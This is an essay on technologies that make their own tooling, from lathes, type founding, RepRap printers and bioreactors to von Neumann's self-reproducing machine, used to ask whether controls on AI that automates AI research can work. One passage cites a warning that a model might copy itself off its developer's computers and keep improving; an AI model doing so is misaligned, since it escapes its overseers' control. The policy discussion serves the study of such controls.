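# Technologies that make their own tools: how they spread, and what became of attempts to control them

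## Tools that make tools: the question and the cases

A power loom makes cloth but can't make another loom, so a mill owner who wants a second one has to buy it from a machine builder. A machine shop can use its lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, to make the shafts, screws and spindles of another lathe. With a few other machines and some castings from a foundry, the shop can build most of the new lathe. Type founders, owners of certain 3D printers and companies that grow cells in tanks can also produce part of their own equipment.

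The difference may matter to anyone who wants to stop a technology from spreading. A country that cannot build looms depends on a foreign supplier for every loom. If it can buy one lathe and use that lathe to make more, the supplier has much less to withhold. Governments have tried to restrict several technologies of this kind. AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors, so people who want to limit the spread of advanced AI have a practical reason to ask how those attempts went.

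### Terms

A product is what a customer wants, such as cloth, a book or a vaccine. Tooling means the machines, moulds, cultures, code or instruments that make it, such as the metal type used to print a book. One object can be both. A lathe is a product to the firm that sells it and tooling to the shop that buys it.

Self-reproduction is the ability of a machine, workshop or industry to make working copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, argue that nothing in principle rules this out, since a single fertilised human cell builds a body of trillions of cells. They are answering the common objection that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. In practice, every industrial example needs people, or parts and materials from elsewhere,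 to complete the copy. Engineers call the share that the technology supplies for itself "closure", and it varies a good deal.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users, places and makers. Lathes diffuse when a Philadelphia shop imports one, and they diffuse more thoroughly when the shop starts building its own to an English pattern. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery divides this process into stages and uses "diffusion" only for the first, when new users gain access. Those users still have to put the technology into production and fit it into their existing systems, while other states may act to contain them. A technology's spread can stall at any of these points.

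One common reason for stalling is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice or from a practitioner and that written instructions do not fully convey. Riding a bicycle requires tacit knowledge, and Montgomery says designing nuclear weapons does too.

A supply-side control, such as a law against exporting a machine, is an attempt to stop a technology spreading by denying others goods, knowledge or people. Governments can also try to reduce demand for the technology, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that this is mainly because most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided against the bomb. When few outsiders badly want a technology, even a weak control will look effective.

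### Four technologies

Machine tools are power-driven machines that cut and shape metal, such as the lathe, the planer (for flat surfaces) and the boring machine (for the insides of cylinders). They can cut the precise metal parts needed for more machine tools, but they cannot supply the iron. *English and American Tool Builders* (Roe, 1916) reports that in 1775 machinists worked mostly with hammer, chisel and file, and the main parts of all machinery were wooden. It places most of the change to modern machine tools between about 1800 and 1840.

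Movable-type printing assembles each page from single, reusable letters. Printers in China and Korea had movable type first, and in Europe it dates from Johannes Gutenberg's work in Mainz around 1450. A type founder can cast thousands of identical letters from one matrix, a small metal block that carries the letter's shape, so people within the craft can make more type cheaply. Joiners and smiths build the press itself.

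A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design. Commercial machines appeared in the 1980s. Open-source printers, whose designs anyone may copy and alter, go back to *Wealth Without Money* (Bowyer, 2004), the founding essay of the RepRap ("replicating rapid prototyper") project at the University of Bath. Alistair Rae reports in Engineer Live the group's claim that a parent machine produced its first "child" in May 2008 and that the child produced a "grandchild" shortly after. According to Free Software Magazine's *RepRap, the replicating machine*, however, the printer makes its own skeleton but needs electronics and raw materials from outside.

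Bioreactors are vessels in which cells grow under controlled conditions. Brewers have used simple ones for thousands of years. The large sterile tanks of modern industry date from the first half of the twentieth century, and wartime penicillin production did much to establish them. Only the cells reproduce. A small culture can seed a larger tank, which can seed an even larger one, but the steel, pumps and sensors come from ordinary suppliers.

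### Early observers of machine-made machines

In 1802 the clergyman William Paley, making a point about God, asked readers to imagine a watch that made another watch using a mould, or a set of files and other tools, inside it. By 1844 Manchester had "machines making machines", which the narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* found a matter for "curious, and even awful, speculation". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas in the nineteenth century, links this new anxiety to a sense that machine reproduction was becoming less far-fetched.

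In *Capital, Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx treated the production of machines by machines as a distinct stage of industry. Skilled handworkers built the first spinning machines and steam engines, and Marx saw two limits in this. Machine industry could expand only as fast as the number of these workers, whose craft was close to an art and whose numbers grew slowly. Some machines, such as the hydraulic press and the modern power loom, also could not be made by hand at all. Industry overcame both limits when it began "to construct machines by machines". This required a strong, controllable source of power, which the steam engine already was, and a way to produce accurate planes, cylinders and cones in metal. Marx credited Henry Maudslay's slide rest, which holds and guides the cutting tool in place of the worker's hand, with making the second possible. *Machinery and Modern Industry in Capital,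 Vol. I, Ch. 15* (2013) mentions that some later writers call the new stage "machinofacture".

Marx's account suggests that a technology will grow faster once it makes its own tooling, because skilled labour is no longer a bottleneck. But he writes in the same chapter that machinery took over the making of machines only gradually, in the first decades of the nineteenth century, and that the giant machines that built the largest engines came into use only in the decade before 1866. Even then, the working parts of many machines, such as spindles, needles and saws, were still mostly made in hand workshops and then fitted into machine-made frames. Marx was also explaining how fast industry could grow where it already existed, not how easily a foreign country could acquire it.

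Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early argument for controlling a technology before it can do any harm. The argument takes up three chapters, which grew out of a letter Butler sent to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He had come to the subject by reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. In the novel, an imaginary author argues that machines are evolving and will eventually rule people. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and wants people to stop the change "while we can still check it", if necessary by destroying the most advanced machines in use.

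In the second of the chapters, *The Machines*, Butler's author answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. The author argues that machines can reproduce even though people have to make them, just as red clover reproduces even though bees have to fertilise it. Nor does every machine have to make its own kind, as a thimble never does. Most ants never breed, and certain classes of machine "may be alone fertile" while the rest do other work. No steam engine ever built another, but each part of the engine has its own special "breeders" elsewhere in industry, because a complicated machine is really "a city or society".

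Commentators still disagree over whether Butler meant to support or criticise Darwin, and a satire is poor evidence about the future of machinery. Butler's analysis of reproduction is sounder. In his terms, the lathe belongs to the fertile class and the loom does not. His "city" also complicates any argument about control. If a machine's parent is a whole industry, then nearly every machine has a parent, including the loom, but a foreign buyer who acquires one machine does not acquire the industry that reproduces it.

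Bowyer's RepRap essay offers a more hopeful version of the theme. He agrees with Marx and Engels that workers are poor because they own no means of production, but he rejects revolution as the solution. He argues that a printer that could copy itself would give them those means peacefully. Bowyer named this "Darwinian Marxism", in a passage that Core77's *Cloning the clone* quotes. He saw wide and rapid spread as the machine's purpose.

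### The thesis

The thesis under test has three premises:

1. Machine tools, printing, open-source 3D printers and bioreactors came to reproduce their tooling.
2. This sped their spread.
3. This is why attempts to control them failed.

We can infer from these cases that AI systems able to do AI research will spread in the same way, and that controls on them will fail in the same way.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Parts lists and workshop practice can settle most of the first premise. The second needs a comparison, because a technology can spread quickly for other reasons. Printing, for example, might have spread quickly because people wanted books. The third contains two claims, that the controls failed and that self-reproduction caused the failure. Smuggling, weak enforcement and the profits of selling abroad could each make controls fail even on a machine that does not reproduce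 itself.

Uranium centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the form of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs, are a useful comparison. They don't make other centrifuges, yet governments have tried for decades to keep them from spreading. If those controls failed too, self-reproduction cannot be the whole explanation for failure. Montgomery disputes that they failed. He calls the net effect of centrifuge diffusion a success for nonproliferation, meaning policy to keep dangerous technology from reaching more states or groups, because buyers struggled with a difficult design and their orders for parts exposed them. He also doubts that 3D printing will do much to spread nuclear weapons, since printing demanding components takes skill and special materials that a digital file does not include.

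The four technologies also differ in how fully they reproduce themselves. Yeast in a tank doubles without any assembly. A machine shop can make more of its own equipment than a printing house can, but it needs skilled people at every step. A RepRap prints its frame, but someone has to supply the motors. The thesis may therefore hold for only some of the four, and a case where it holds is a guide to AI only to the extent that AI resembles that case.

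### The inference to AI

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Observers disagreed about how far this would go when CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on it in July 2025. Some took the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that fully automated research was on the way, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In the first view, an AI system is like a lathe, which is both a product and a tool for making other lathes.

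Some writers on AI policy already draw part of the inference, for reasons unrelated to lathes or printing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated development makes dangerous capabilities more likely to proliferate, because a stolen model, or one that copies itself off its developer's computers, could then keep improving itself or other systems. Someone who steals an ordinary product gets only what it can already do.

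Scher (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which examines how governments could check that nobody was breaking an international halt. The people who can advance the most capable AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to track. Most AI research still needs both these experts and compute (chips and time on them). Once AI systems can do the research well enough, Scher writes, "only compute is needed". This change resembles the one Marx described in machine building, where a small number of skilled workers limited growth until machines took over their task.

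AI is easier to copy than any of the older technologies. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that anyone with a copy can run or copy again like any other file. Running the model takes chips, however, which the technology cannot make for itself, and a small number of companies fabricate the most advanced ones. Scher expects that anyone automating forbidden research would need both the weights of a capable model and chips that no inspector was watching. Chips and data centres are the only ingredient of AI research with much of a physical footprint, which ought to help inspectors. But research takes relatively few chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for any agreement to forbid such research.

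## What counts as a technology making its own tools

Whether a lathe or an AI system counts as making its own tools depends on how complete the copy has to be and how much help the maker may have. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study the question formally. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he asked whether one machine could, in principle, build another as complicated as itself.

### Von Neumann's machine

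Von Neumann took seriously the objection that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which contains his later lectures, he remarks that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another must hold a full description of it and the means to carry it out, so each generation ought to be simpler than the last. Living things are the obvious exception, and von Neumann concluded that the rule holds only below a certain level of complexity. Above that level, a machine can build its equal or something better. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of simple parts, but he had no good estimate.

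To show that such a machine was possible, he designed one on paper. The version in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, his lecture of 1948, has four components:

- a builder, which constructs any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller, which runs the builder and the copier in the right order;
- a set of instructions, which describes the builder, the copier and the controller.

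The machine sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. The controller starts the builder, which follows the instructions to assemble a new builder, copier and controller. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the instructions, and puts the duplicate into the new machine before releasing it. The new machine has everything the original had and can repeat the process.

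The separate copying step avoids an infinite regress. If the instructions had to describe the entire machine, they would have to include a description of themselves, which would include another description, and so on. Von Neumann's instructions describe only the rest of the machine, which follows them once and copies them once. He compared their role to that of a gene.

None of the four components can reproduce alone, although the combination can. Likewise, whether a lathe can reproduce depends on what else is in the workshop. Von Neumann also showed that if the instructions describe some further object, the machine will build that object as well as a copy of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, calls a machine that can do general manufacturing in this way a "maker-replicator". Industry has little use for a machine that can make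 only copies of itself.

Von Neumann's design doesn't specify where the parts come from, and he put off the question of energy. He admitted that by taking the parts as given he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. His result therefore shows only that self-reproduction is logically possible, and leaves open whether any workshop can do it.

### Manufacture, assembly and help

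*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), a paper on the open-source printer of that name, distinguishes self-manufacturing from self-assembly. Self-manufacturing is a machine's ability to make some or all of its own parts from raw materials. Self-assembly is its ability to put supplied parts together into a copy of itself. Von Neumann's machine self-assembles but manufactures nothing, as does a 2003 robot that put together a copy of itself from ready-made sections in 135 seconds. A printer that makes its own brackets but needs a person to bolt them together is self-manufacturing but does not self-assemble.

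What counts as a raw material is partly a matter of judgement. A finished circuit board might qualify, or a plain copper-covered board, or only the copper, glass and resin. Jones and colleagues borrow a legal test and ask what a reasonable person would say.

They also distinguish unaided from assisted reproduction. In unaided reproduction, which they call "autotrophic", a system copies itself directly from raw materials. No artificial machine had done this when they wrote. In assisted reproduction, the machine has some of the necessary abilities, and people or something else must supply the rest.

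Jones and colleagues argue that a machine that needs help can still count as reproducing, because a stricter test would rule out almost all living things. Nearly all species depend on others to survive and breed, and only a few microbes that live on minerals can manage alone. The paper quotes Butler's remark about the clover and the bee. Jones and colleagues planned for people to take the bee's role, assembling new printers in return for the useful things a printer makes.

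This is a fair answer, but if any amount of help is allowed, then a loom also reproduces, with the help of a loom factory. The label "assisted" is therefore not very informative unless someone lists the help involved.

Jones and colleagues also distinguish replication, where the copy meets set tolerances and works as well as the original, from reproduction, where the copy is only approximate. A technology can spread through rough copies if each one does useful work and can produce the next.

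### One machine or a whole workshop

In 1980 a NASA team considered how a factory on the Moon could build more of itself out of lunar soil. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) presents two designs. The first, "unit replication", comes from an earlier NASA memorandum, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems*. In this design, a factory builds complete, separate duplicates, and each duplicate builds more. In the second, "unit growth", a 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon and enlarges itself to a planned size. Both designs are whole factories with sections for processing materials, making parts and assembling them. The team noticed that the two designs became more alike as the work went on.

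Jones and colleagues sharpen this pair into a choice between one device that makes all its own parts and a collection of machines that makes every machine in the collection. The single device might be small enough to fit in a home, but it is much harder to build because a conventional tool has one function. A lathe, for example, is good at making round parts, but many of its own parts are not round.

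The collective version looks much more practical. Freitas and Merkle reprint a 1980 study by William Bradley, a NASA consultant who set out to check von Neumann's claim that a machine shop could in principle copy any machine, including its own. Bradley had visited the Sprout-Waldron Company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, which made machinery for farms and paper mills. It had a foundry, a machine shop, a woodworking shop and a toolroom that maintained the lathes and milling machines. Bradley thought the complex, except possibly the foundry, could duplicate itself with human help.

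Bradley's test is simply to list the parts of every machine in the shop. If the shop can make every part listed, it can make another shop, provided that people operate it properly and supply energy and materials. His list of outside supplies included power, drive belts or electric motors, abrasives, heating equipment for hardening tools, and steel in rods, strips and plates. He could also imagine a "one-machine shop", a modified lathe that would mill and drill as well as turn. The difference between a single machine and a workshop may therefore be one of degree.

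Even simple materials can reproduce collectively. *Cyclic fabrication systems* (Sitaker, 2020) describes loops in which each material shapes the next. Damp sand packed around a wax pattern can form a mould for molten steel, a steel mould can shape pewter, and a pewter mould can shape more wax. Somebody who owned only the pewter mould could not start the process. Likewise, a single lathe is not enough for a foreign buyer of machine tools, who needs a set of different machines that can make one another.

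The NASA team proposed a further check, the "Fertility Test". When a robot builds a copy of itself, that copy must also build a copy, because it may lack some ability that the original had. The test works equally well for real industries. Importers fail it if they assemble one machine from foreign parts but cannot make a second without more of those parts.

### Closure and how to measure it

A technology has full closure when it supplies everything a copy needs. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* frames this as a requirement that the system's output equal or exceed everything the system consists of. The team looked for closure in matter, energy and information. A factory that makes all its parts but takes orders from a control room on Earth has matter closure but not information closure. For full closure, a factory must also make enough of each part, and do so fast enough.

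A fully closed factory has to make all its components and also the tools that make those components, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out. Those tools have parts of their own, which may require more tools. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools needed to make each kind add, on average, half a new kind to the list. The list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and approaches a total of 2,000. If each kind adds one or more new kinds on average, the list grows forever and the factory can never be fully closed.

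Engineers often stop short of full closure. The NASA team reviewed studies of manufacturing in space, which estimated that 90 to 96% closure was attainable for certain products. The remaining parts, called "vitamin parts", include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle draw a parallel with people, who reproduce but have to get vitamin C from food, while most other vertebrates make their own.

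The last few percent of closure take a disproportionate amount of raw material. The NASA team calculated that a lunar factory could pass 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new factory. Reaching 100% would take 45 kilograms if the design used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms if it used the 84 elements in an estimate based on American industry. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% from Earth might well be cheaper. Manufacturers on Earth face a similar choice when they can buy a good bearing nearby, so a technology may depend on outsiders for parts that its owners could make if they had to.

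Closure figures also depend on the unit of measurement. A hypothetical small machine cuts parts out of aluminium bars, including most of the parts for a copy of itself. Of the copy's 200 parts, the machine makes 180 and the owner buys the other 20: four motors, twelve bearings, two hardened cutters, a power supply and an electronic controller. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Whole copy | Supplied by the machine | Supplied from outside | Closure |
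|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Weight | 40 kg | 30 kg | 10 kg | 75% |
| Hours of work | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Value | $2,000 | $300 | $1,700 | 15% |

Depending on the measure, this machine is 90% or 15% self-made. The figure for weight assumes that aluminium bars are freely available, as soil is on the Moon. If the owner has to buy the bars, all 40 kilograms come from outside.

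Now suppose the owner learns to make the twelve bearings, which cost $10 each. Closure by count rises to 96% and closure by value to 21%. The owner still can't finish a copy without the controller, which is one part in 200. Value is a better guide than count in this case because the controller costs $700. Value can also mislead. The two cutters cost $100 together, but if only one firm knows how to harden them, that firm can stop all copying by refusing to sell.

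Weight is especially misleading for electronics. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* mentions a measure called the Tukey Ratio, which divides the mass of outside supplies by the mass of all the inputs to a copy. A few ounces of microchips hardly affect it, but making them takes many tons of equipment, as an engineer quoted by Freitas and Merkle observes. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of machine to chips at about 35,000 to one. The owner of the invented machine would need another industry, not just a little more work, to make the missing half a percent.

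### Growth and the scarcest input

Self-reproduction attracts attention chiefly because of what it does to growth. If every machine makes one copy of itself in a time T, and every copy starts work at once, the number of machines after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start and T is the doubling time. One machine that doubles weekly becomes two after a week, four after two weeks and 1,024 after ten.

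A factory can grow faster than this if its finished sections start work before the rest is complete. Freitas and Merkle compare the effect to compound interest. At 100% a year, money doubles in a year if interest is added once, but grows by a factor of about 2.72 if interest is added continuously. *Feasibility*, the part of the NASA study that deals with growth, starts from a 100-ton factory that can make its own weight in new equipment each year. After ten working years, the first of which is spent on setup, simple doubling gives 512 factories and the faster method gives 12,367.

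These figures assume that nothing runs out. Freitas and Merkle write that continuous exponential growth requires abundant materials, energy and information, enough space, somewhere to put the waste, and no excessive breakdown or outside restriction. When one of these conditions fails, growth becomes slower than exponential or stops.

Suppose that each copy of the weekly-doubling machine needs one purchased kit, containing a motor and a controller, and that the supplier can deliver 1,000 kits a week. The limit makes no difference for the first ten weeks, because even in the tenth week the owners need only 512 kits. In the eleventh week, 1,024 machines are ready to copy themselves, but only 1,000 kits arrive. From then on the population grows by 1,000 a week. After 52 weeks there are 1,024 + 42 × 1,000, or about 43,000, machines, compared with 4.5 quadrillion without the limit.

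The example assumes that the supplier makes kits to order. If unused kits from the early weeks pile up in a warehouse, the total after a year is higher, about 52,000, but still limited by the supply of kits. By then the machines' ability to reproduce no longer affects the rate of growth. A machine that could double every day would reach the ceiling sooner and then add the same 1,000 a week.

In the long run, production is limited by the outside input that is scarcest relative to what each copy needs. If 1,000 kits arrive each week but there are only 300 trained fitters, who can each assemble one machine a week, only 300 machines can be built a week. In Marx's account, a shortage of skilled labour held back machine building in this way. Training more fitters would raise the limit. If kits were the scarcest input, redesigning the machine to need half a kit or opening a second kit factory would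 raise it.

The scarcest input is also the natural one to control. A government could slow the spread of the machine by restricting the kits, as long as few firms make them, buyers have no substitute and inspectors can tell where they go. Restricting the aluminium parts would achieve nothing, because every owner can make them. AI policymakers are interested in chips for the same reason. Designers who want a machine to spread can do the opposite. Jones and colleagues required every part that their printer could not make to be cheap and widely available.

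Even when such a control works, it does nothing about existing machines, and it has little effect if it comes after owners have stockpiled kits. It also gives owners a strong reason to learn to make the kits themselves.

### Three things that look like self-reproduction

A product that is easy to copy may spread very fast without making any tooling. Anyone with a computer can copy a film or a spreadsheet program at almost no cost, but the computer does the copying, and the file does not help make computers. Computer viruses are a partial exception. Freitas and Merkle treat them as proof that full information closure is possible, because a virus supplies all the instructions for its own duplication, although it still needs somebody else's machine to run on.

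Improving with practice is also different from making tools. A shipyard's tenth ship of a given design usually takes fewer hours than its first because the workers have learned the job, but their learning doesn't create a second yard. Practice can lower the price of a technology and so help it spread, whether or not the technology makes any of its own equipment.

The hardest case to separate from replication is a tool that makes better tools. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* distinguishes replication, which adds another machine of the same kind, from what it calls evolution, an increase in the complexity of a machine's structure or function. A workshop that uses its lathe to build a more accurate one and then scraps the original has improved its equipment but still owns one lathe. Yeast in a brewer's tank multiplies without getting better at brewing. Some technologies, such as machine tools,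 both replicate and improve. AI research by AI systems is mainly improvement, since its product is a better model, and copying the old one takes no research. The formula for doubling machines doesn't automatically apply to a series of improvements, because the tenth improvement may be much harder to find than the first.

### Testing the definition

A photocopier does not count as making its own tools, because it can reproduce its manual and engineering drawings but none of its parts. In von Neumann's terms, it is a copier without a builder. He described the copier as "nothing more subtle" than a machine for duplicating punched tape.

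A printing press considered by itself also fails the test. It can print instructions for building presses, which may greatly help a carpenter, but instructions are only one of the inputs. The printing trade as a whole partly passes, because it casts its own type but relies on other trades for the press.

A seed easily satisfies the Fertility Test because it grows into a plant that bears more seeds of the same kind, and those seeds can do the same. The process requires soil, water, light and, for some plants, pollination by bees. A farmer can eat the grain as a product or plant it as tooling. Von Neumann suggested that a true self-reproducer should also be able to pass on changes to its descendants, a condition meant to exclude growing crystals, which copy themselves in a sense. Seeds meet this condition too.

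A whole national industry meets the test most fully. Freitas and Merkle quote the argument that the factories of the United States must collectively be able to make more factories, or there would be none now. Some critics reply that the system depends on human workers, whom factories don't make. Freitas and Merkle answer that an economy that produces all its own structure is self-replicating, whoever controls it. That is reasonable, but it makes the test too easy, because the loom also passes as a member of Butler's "city".

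Henry Ford's huge River Rouge complex near Detroit fails the test. It took in iron ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of the cars it produced, but to reproduce itself it would also have had to make blast furnaces, presses and machine tools. The NASA team wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy".

A useful definition therefore has to specify the size of the unit. For studying how a technology spreads, the right unit is whatever a new owner can realistically acquire, such as a machine, a workshop or a culture of cells. A technology makes its own tools to the extent that this owner can use one working unit to produce another, which can produce a third. How independent the owner becomes of the original supplier depends on who controls the inputs the owner still has to get from outside.

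## Machine tools: making an accurate machine with a less accurate one

A parts list can show that a machine shop can make every part of another machine shop, but it doesn't show how accurate those parts will be. With a hand tool, accuracy depends on the worker's eye and hand, but in a machine tool, slides, bearings and screws hold the cutter to a fixed path, and the finished surface copies that path. A lathe with crooked guides cuts crooked shafts. If a shop builds those shafts into another lathe, the new machine should have the old one's faults and a few of its own, and after several generations the machines should be useless.

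Machine tools became far more accurate between 1775 and 1850, although mechanics had to build each generation with the tools they already had.

### Boring a cylinder

Inaccurate tools delayed James Watt's improved steam engine for a decade. He thought of it in 1765, but it needed a piston that fitted closely inside an iron cylinder, and nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately. Roe quotes Watt's complaint that one cylinder, 18 inches across, was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in the other at its worst point. Watt packed the piston with cork, oiled rags and old hats, but it still leaked.

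In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton designed a boring machine with the cutter at the end of a long, thin bar. The bar was too weak to hold the cutter steady, so the cutter head rested on the rough inside of the casting and tended to follow the errors it was meant to remove. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends, so that the hole took its shape from the turning of the bar. Two years later Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was nowhere wrong by more than the thickness of an old shilling.

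A machine can make another more accurate than itself partly because a motion can be more regular than the surfaces of the machine that produces it. A cutter turning about a fixed axis cuts a circle even if the bar carrying it is not quite round. This works well for holes and shafts, but mechanics also needed flat surfaces and screws with uniform threads.

### Three plates

A planer needs flat guides to move the metal back and forth under a tool. Mechanics made the first guides by hand, using a method that requires nothing flat to begin with.

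The mechanic takes three roughly flat iron plates, A, B and C, smears a thin coat of dye on A and lays B on top. The high spots on B pick up the dye. The mechanic shaves them down with a hand scraper and repeats the test until the dye marks B evenly all over. The scraper doesn't have to be accurate, because it removes very little metal at a time and the dye shows where to use it.

Two plates are not enough, because they can fit each other perfectly without being flat if one bulges where the other is hollow. Suppose plate A bulges in the middle by four thousandths of an inch, and the mechanic scrapes B and C to fit it. B and C are now each hollow by four thousandths, so when the mechanic puts them together, they touch only near the edges, with a gap of eight thousandths in the middle. Scraping the edges of both equally until they fit would make them flat, but in practice the amounts differ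 a little. If B ends up hollow by one thousandth and C bulges by one thousandth, they fit each other, but the error is a quarter of what it was. The mechanic then scrapes A to fit B, compares A with C, and continues in this way.

The algebra is short. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane at points that meet. If every pair fits, then

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

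The first two equations give a = c, and the third then gives 2a = 0. All three heights must be zero, so the plates are flat.

The one exception is that three plates with the same slight twist can also fit in every pair, because laying a plate face down reverses it from left to right. The mechanic can detect the twist by giving one plate a quarter turn and testing again.

Joseph Whitworth, a Manchester toolmaker, publicised the method in an 1840 paper. He preferred scraping to the common practice of grinding plates together with abrasive powder. Henry Maudslay's workshop in London, where Whitworth had worked, already used flat reference plates, so Whitworth probably refined the method rather than inventing it.

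Once a shop has a flat plate, it can use the plate to test the guides of a planer, and the planer can then do the slow work of flattening parts. Richard Roberts, another of Maudslay's former workmen, built a planer in 1817. Chipping and filing a large flat part by hand cost 12 shillings (144 pence) per square foot, while planing it cost one penny.

### Correcting a screw

A screw-cutting lathe has a long master screw, called the lead screw, geared to the workpiece. As the workpiece turns, the lead screw moves the cutting tool along the workpiece, and the tool cuts a spiral thread. If the lead screw has ten threads to the inch and both turn at the same speed, the new screw also has ten. If the workpiece turns twice as fast as the lead screw, the new screw has twenty. Changing the gears changes the thread spacing, but errors in the lead screw still pass into the new screw.

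Small random errors are the easiest to reduce. The lead screw drives a nut that moves the tool. A long nut grips many threads at once, so a thread slightly too far forward partly cancels one slightly too far back. If the errors are independent, averaging over n threads reduces them by a factor of √n. Maudslay once made a screw five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch, for marking the scales of astronomical instruments. Its 12-inch nut gripped 600 threads, enough in the ideal case to reduce random errors by a factor of about 24.

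Averaging doesn't help if all the threads are slightly too far apart. The mechanic then has to measure the error and correct for it. Suppose 120 turns of a lead screw should move the tool 12 inches but move it 12.012 inches. The mechanic can fit a sloping bar beside the screw. The bar turns the nut slightly as it travels, holding the tool back by a thousandth of an inch in every inch. If the measurement was accurate to two thousandths of an inch over the whole length, the lathe will now cut a screw six times as accurate as its own. The mechanic installs the new screw in the lathe, measures more finely and repeats the process.

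A machinist can space a screw's thread evenly without a perfect ruler. If a short metal gauge spans ten turns at one end of the screw and slightly more at the other, the spacing is uneven, whatever the gauge's exact length. The machinist needs an outside standard only to make an inch on the screw equal an inch elsewhere.

In both methods, the extra accuracy comes from a comparison, which a person uses to decide where to remove metal or move the tool. If lathes copied their own screws without this correction, each generation would be less accurate than the last.

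The methods of comparison came partly from instrument making. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022), in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, argue that British toolmakers of the 1820s and 1830s relied on techniques of exact measurement that instrument makers had developed for navigation and astronomy. Jesse Ramsden, the leading London instrument maker, built an accurate all-metal screw-cutting lathe in 1777, about twenty years before Maudslay's, and published details of it. In the previous section's terms, precise measurement was an outside input that machine shops later learned to supply themselves. When Whitworth set up in Manchester in 1833, his workers considered a sixteenth of an inch close to perfection. By the 1850s his shop was adjusting machines to a ten-thousandth of an inch.

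### Workshops that founded workshops

Others built the slide rest, the tool holder that Marx thought so important, before Maudslay did. Roe finds one in a French encyclopedia of 1772 and says that a 1717 edition shows it too. At least four other people in Britain and America had some claim to the invention, and David Wilkinson of Rhode Island patented one in 1798. Roe still credits Maudslay, because he built it well enough to be generally useful and the modern slide rest descends from his version.

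*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) mentions two good French designs that nobody in France developed further. Jacques de Vaucanson made a lathe with a slide rest around 1750, and a man named Senot, about whom historians know almost nothing else, made a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay.

Roe draws the many descendants of Maudslay's shop as a family tree. Maudslay began in 1789 under the lockmaker Joseph Bramah, for whom he devised machinery to make small lock parts. The men who later worked in Maudslay's own shop included Roberts, Whitworth, Joseph Clement, who built planers and standardised screw threads, and James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer. Whitworth also worked for Clement, cutting gears for Charles Babbage's calculating engine. These men learned methods as well as the designs of particular machines, and most of them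 set up shops that trained others.

Maudslay's best-known set of machines had much less influence than his workmen did. Between 1800 and 1808 the Portsmouth naval dockyard installed 44 machines to make wooden pulley blocks for ships. Maudslay built them for Marc Brunel and Samuel Bentham, and they made interchangeable parts decades before most factories could. Yet Roe reports that they ran for two generations with little effect on the rest of British manufacturing, and that in 1855 Britain imported American machinery to make guns with interchangeable parts.

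Roe traces much of the American toolmaking trade to the gun factories of New England. Francis Pratt and Amos Whitney worked at Samuel Colt's armoury in Hartford before they founded Pratt & Whitney, which made machine tools. Worcester Warner and Ambrose Swasey left Pratt & Whitney to start their own firm, which settled in Cleveland. Each shop trained people who could found another, so the trade passes the Fertility Test, at least if the people count as part of the shop.

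A family tree of this kind is biased toward shops that succeeded, and contains little about trained men who failed or successful builders who taught themselves. For the later American history, Roe also relied largely on what people in the trade told him. The general pattern is still credible because business records show that toolmaking became established quickly in new places. In *Changing Production of Metalworking Machinery, 1860–1920*, Robertson (1966) reproduces estimates that Cincinnati had 6 machine-tool firms in 1880 and 29 in 1900, a doubling time of about nine years.

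### From guns to bicycles and cars

American toolmakers also carried methods from one industry to another. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, Rosenberg (1963) explains this by what he calls technological convergence. Rifles and sewing machines are very different products, but their factories cut, drill and smooth metal in much the same ways, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one customer could sell the solution to the next.

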